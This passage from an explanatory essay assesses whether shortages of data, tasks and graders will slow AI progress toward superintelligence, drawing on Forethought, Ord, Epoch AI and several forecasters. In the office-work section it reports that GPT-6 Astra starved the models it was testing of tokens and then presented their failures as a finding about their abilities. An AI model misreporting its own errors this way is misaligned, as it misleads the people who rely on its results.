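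A company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones. Forethought expects companies to overcome the problem by improving synthetic data, training methods and models' ability to learn from material in their context. That work would take time, so progress would be slower than predicted by forecasts that ignore the problem.

### When a delay stops progress from speeding up

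Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps apply about equally to every advance. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes both steps 50 percent longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, and progress still speeds up.

This depends heavily on the slowdown from a shortage of data staying roughly constant. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with no shortage, each taking two-thirds as long as the last. The table multiplies those times by different slowdown factors. Its last column gives the total time for all future advances if the pattern continues indefinitely.

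| Delay factors | First advance | Second | Third | All advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 3 years |
| Constant (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 18 | 12 | 8 | 4.5 years |
| Growing by a fifth (1.5, 1.8, 2.16) | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 7.5 years |
| Growing by half (1.5, 2.25, 3.375) | 18 | 18 | 18 | No limit |
| Doubling (1.5, 3, 6) | 18 | 24 | 32 | No limit |

With a constant delay, progress speeds up just as it would have, only later. If the delay grows by half each time, every advance takes 18 months and the speeding up ends. In general, if each advance would otherwise take a fraction s of the time of the previous one, and the delay factor grows g-fold with each advance, progress speeds up only if

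s × g < 1.

In this example, s is 2/3, so g has to stay below 1.5. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the software explosion take more than twice as long. The total doubles from 3 years to 6 if the delay grows by just 12.5 percent with each advance, so the forecast holds here only if the delay grows no faster than that.

Forethought expects a constant handicap because AI above the human level lacks human data equally at every step. But the same lack can become a greater handicap each time. People may be able to check work slightly better than their own but not work that is far better. New techniques also tend to build on earlier ones, so an AI that never fully understood one technique may understand the next even less.

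The handicap could instead shrink, because each advance might improve how AI learns. Forethought expects AI to eventually become much better than people at mastering new ideas, since thousands of copies can practice in parallel. Forethought doesn't measure which tendency is stronger. A commenter on its newsletter suggested that research might not accelerate at all until AI needs about as little data as people do, because a researcher's judgment has to keep up with a changing field.

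Current models show little ability to learn from experience. For a benchmark that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described in July, models repeatedly played a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from doing so. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Davidson and other optimists expect a solution fairly soon, because people learn from so little data that it must be possible. Human learning does prove that it is possible, but it doesn't indicate how long finding a solution will take.

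### Can AI learn a job from recordings?

Even if AI becomes as sample-efficient as people, it will still need to see how people do each job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in an occupation record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. That would provide about 333 years of experience, which Forethought rounds down to 300.

The cost would be manageable because the people would be doing their normal work. If each received an extra $1,000 a month for being recorded, the data for one occupation would cost $4 million. Covering the roughly 800 occupations that Mercor's chief executive counts in the United States would cost about $3.2 billion.

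Recording 1,000 people for the same four months produces 333 years of data, but it covers much less than 333 years of one person's work would. Recordings of accountants from May to August miss closing the books in December. A lawyer might open a case during those months and learn only two years later whether the strategy worked. Forethought says that skills specific to one role would also take longer to learn, since AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

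A more basic objection is that a method developed on simulated computer tasks may not work on real jobs. Forethought responds that a training algorithm can work in new domains even when the model it trained does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that trained it, AlphaZero, can learn both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, but people can also use it to learn string theory.

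This is a good reply to the evidence of weak transfer between environments described earlier, since those experiments tested trained models. The AlphaZero example is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because chess and Go have exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so the algorithm never had to learn from scarce or ambiguous feedback. The transformer is a closer parallel, but it needed large amounts of data in each new field. Forethought suggests testing candidate algorithms on very different software, such as the game World of Warcraft and old government computer systems, before relying on them elsewhere.

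Sample efficiency also can't help where nobody has recorded the relevant data. An AI can't learn a surgeon's touch from notes that never mention it, and a simulation of surgery is useful only if someone can check it against real operations.

### Companies that keep their data

Much of the existing data belongs to companies with good reasons to keep it private. If an insurer shares its claims records with an AI company, its competitors may soon be able to use the same knowledge. Forethought acknowledges that companies refuse by default today, and that the winning sales pitch to businesses is "we will never train on your data".

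Forethought expects AI companies to overcome this by paying enough. The AI company could offer the insurer more than its expected future profits, because the data would be worth more across the economy. But Forethought gives an example in which such deals fail. Suppose Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, AI raises the industry's total profits to $9. If only two sell, total profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 because it controls the missing ingredient, leaving the sellers with 50 cents each.

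So no two companies want to sell without the third. Even if all three agree, at least one will get $3 or less and could do better by holding out for $4. They would all gain by selling together and splitting the $9 equally, but they might never coordinate.

Forethought puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use the model. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns from much less data. A firm with 20 accountants would provide under seven years of experience in four months, compared with 333 years from the pooled recordings. Employees may also resist training their replacements, and managers may not trust the AI company to keep its word. Forethought still guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion, because once one firm adopts it, the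 others will struggle to avoid doing the same.

### How much can a model learn from one score?

The most common way of training a model on built tasks may also teach it very little per hour of computing. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. Picking the right one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Most tokens become fairly predictable as training goes on, so Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits for most of the run.

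In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a score. The most that the score can tell it, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the pass rate. This is 1 bit when half the attempts pass and only 0.14 bits at a pass rate of 2 percent. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides at most 0.000001.

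At 3 bits per token, 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text contain about 13.5 terabytes of information. If a developer runs 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, the scores contain at most 0.8 megabytes in total.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything its data could teach. Knowing whether a repair worked is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Graders can give more information by awarding partial credit, and Forethought notes that scoring each step of a long task could provide a large one-time increase in that information. If a task has 50 steps and the grader passes or fails each one, the limit rises from 1 bit to 50.

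Since RL has improved models, Ord suspects that the loss is mainly in breadth. RL can take a model past human experts at the tasks it practices, while pretraining taught it thousands of subjects that nobody set out to teach it. If this is right, new models will gain fewer unplanned abilities, and developers will have to build data for more of the skills they want. The weak transfer between RL environments fits this hypothesis, although the experiments used small models and didn't measure information.

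Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to a post by Ord about how much extra RL compute developers need. Ord had compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute to answer mathematics problems raised the model's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match the larger gain.

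Epoch AI objected that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also pointed to smaller experiments in which an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably improved the slope since o1, so how much RL compute a developer needs depends partly on its data.

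Epoch AI also expects the cost of running models to be less of a burden than Ord suggests. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, but warns that cheap models trained to imitate stronger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Falling costs do not address Ord's point about bits per token, which concerns how much a model can learn from each attempt.

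### Better environments and the existing trend

Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that better RL environments would help the trend in capabilities continue but wouldn't necessarily make it steeper, although some people expect a jump once developers replace the crude environments they started with. Better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Progress would slow without a steady supply of such advances, many of which look exceptional to the people who work on them.

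Even if companies have only recently started to take environments seriously, Greenblatt expects the overall pace of progress to change little, because the extra effort would come from other projects that were nearly as useful. AI that builds its own environments could speed up progress, but Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually. An engineer needs perhaps a few days to make a good new class of environment, so to do it mostly alone, AI would have to succeed at least 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In 2025 Greenblatt thought that was about three years away.

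Results since then partly support this view. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The rate for models that don't reason at length is 6 points a year. Greenblatt was right that progress would be steady, but the switch to reasoning models more than doubled its speed.

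*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a late 2026 thread by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, covers each company's progress separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then progressed at a steady rate. nostalgebraist suggests both speed-ups may come from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, new kinds of training data can produce a jump, but Anthropic's recent jump is weak evidence of a loop in which AI makes AI research ever faster.

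Other evidence suggests that AI has already sped up some research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR credited AI with 80 percent of the past year's acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments, and that compute also adds to progress. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

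### Is better data counted as better algorithms?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, more than larger training runs, has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

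The usual measurements of software progress can't separate better algorithms from better data, so they don't show that data is becoming less important. If a developer removes junk from its corpus and then reaches the same capability with less compute, a study of training compute counts the saving as software progress. On one measure, Reflection AI's quality filter alone helped as much as 35 percent more compute would have. Forethought says a large fraction of what researchers call algorithmic progress could plausibly come from better data, and that if so, its own past forecasts may have been too aggressive.

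If better data and better algorithms contributed equally to the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Epoch AI estimates, each would provide a factor of about 2.4. A 36-fold gain would then take four years instead of two if data stopped improving. Nobody outside the companies knows the real split. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in software gains, which would show how much the trend would slow without better data.

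Kaplan's post also includes evidence about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Post-training made much of the difference in these cases, so a company with good tasks and graders can keep improving a model for some time without a better pretraining corpus.

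Pretraining shows no sign of stalling either. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If a shortage of text were already severe, the loss should be leveling off. Gains in measured capabilities didn't speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. One possibility is that better text prediction now adds less to the skills that benchmarks test.

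### Mathematics and office work

Progress has been fastest where software or a short answer key can check the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and the model has helped solve mathematics problems that had been open for years. It does not lead in every technical field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

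Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the same standards that they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

A score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model could take over 65 percent of the work. Epoch AI would have either rejected each output or sent it back for changes, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart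 too cluttered to read easily.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. A shortage of good tasks and graders could explain this, since developers can produce checkable mathematics problems far more easily than they can score a chart's clarity. But the test doesn't show whether more data would fix the problem. A model that reports its own setup error as a discovery might need a better learning method, and more examples of good experiments might not help much.

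Progress on paid work has also continued. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Epoch AI has also dropped basic chart-making from its test, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try and Epoch's staff now partly automate this work.

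### Forecasts in November 2026

AI's rapid gains in mathematics also led Patel to shorten the timelines in earlier forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The new forecast resembles Forethought's sequence, in which AI research comes first and the rest of the economy follows.

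Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Someone can therefore believe that developers should spend heavily on RL environments and still doubt that this will soon automate everything.

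Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their forecast depends less on data than the other forecasts do, because they expect how quickly people and organizations change to determine how soon AI affects the economy. A hospital that bought a perfectly trained scheduling system would still have to change its staffing rules, retrain its managers and decide who is responsible for mistakes.
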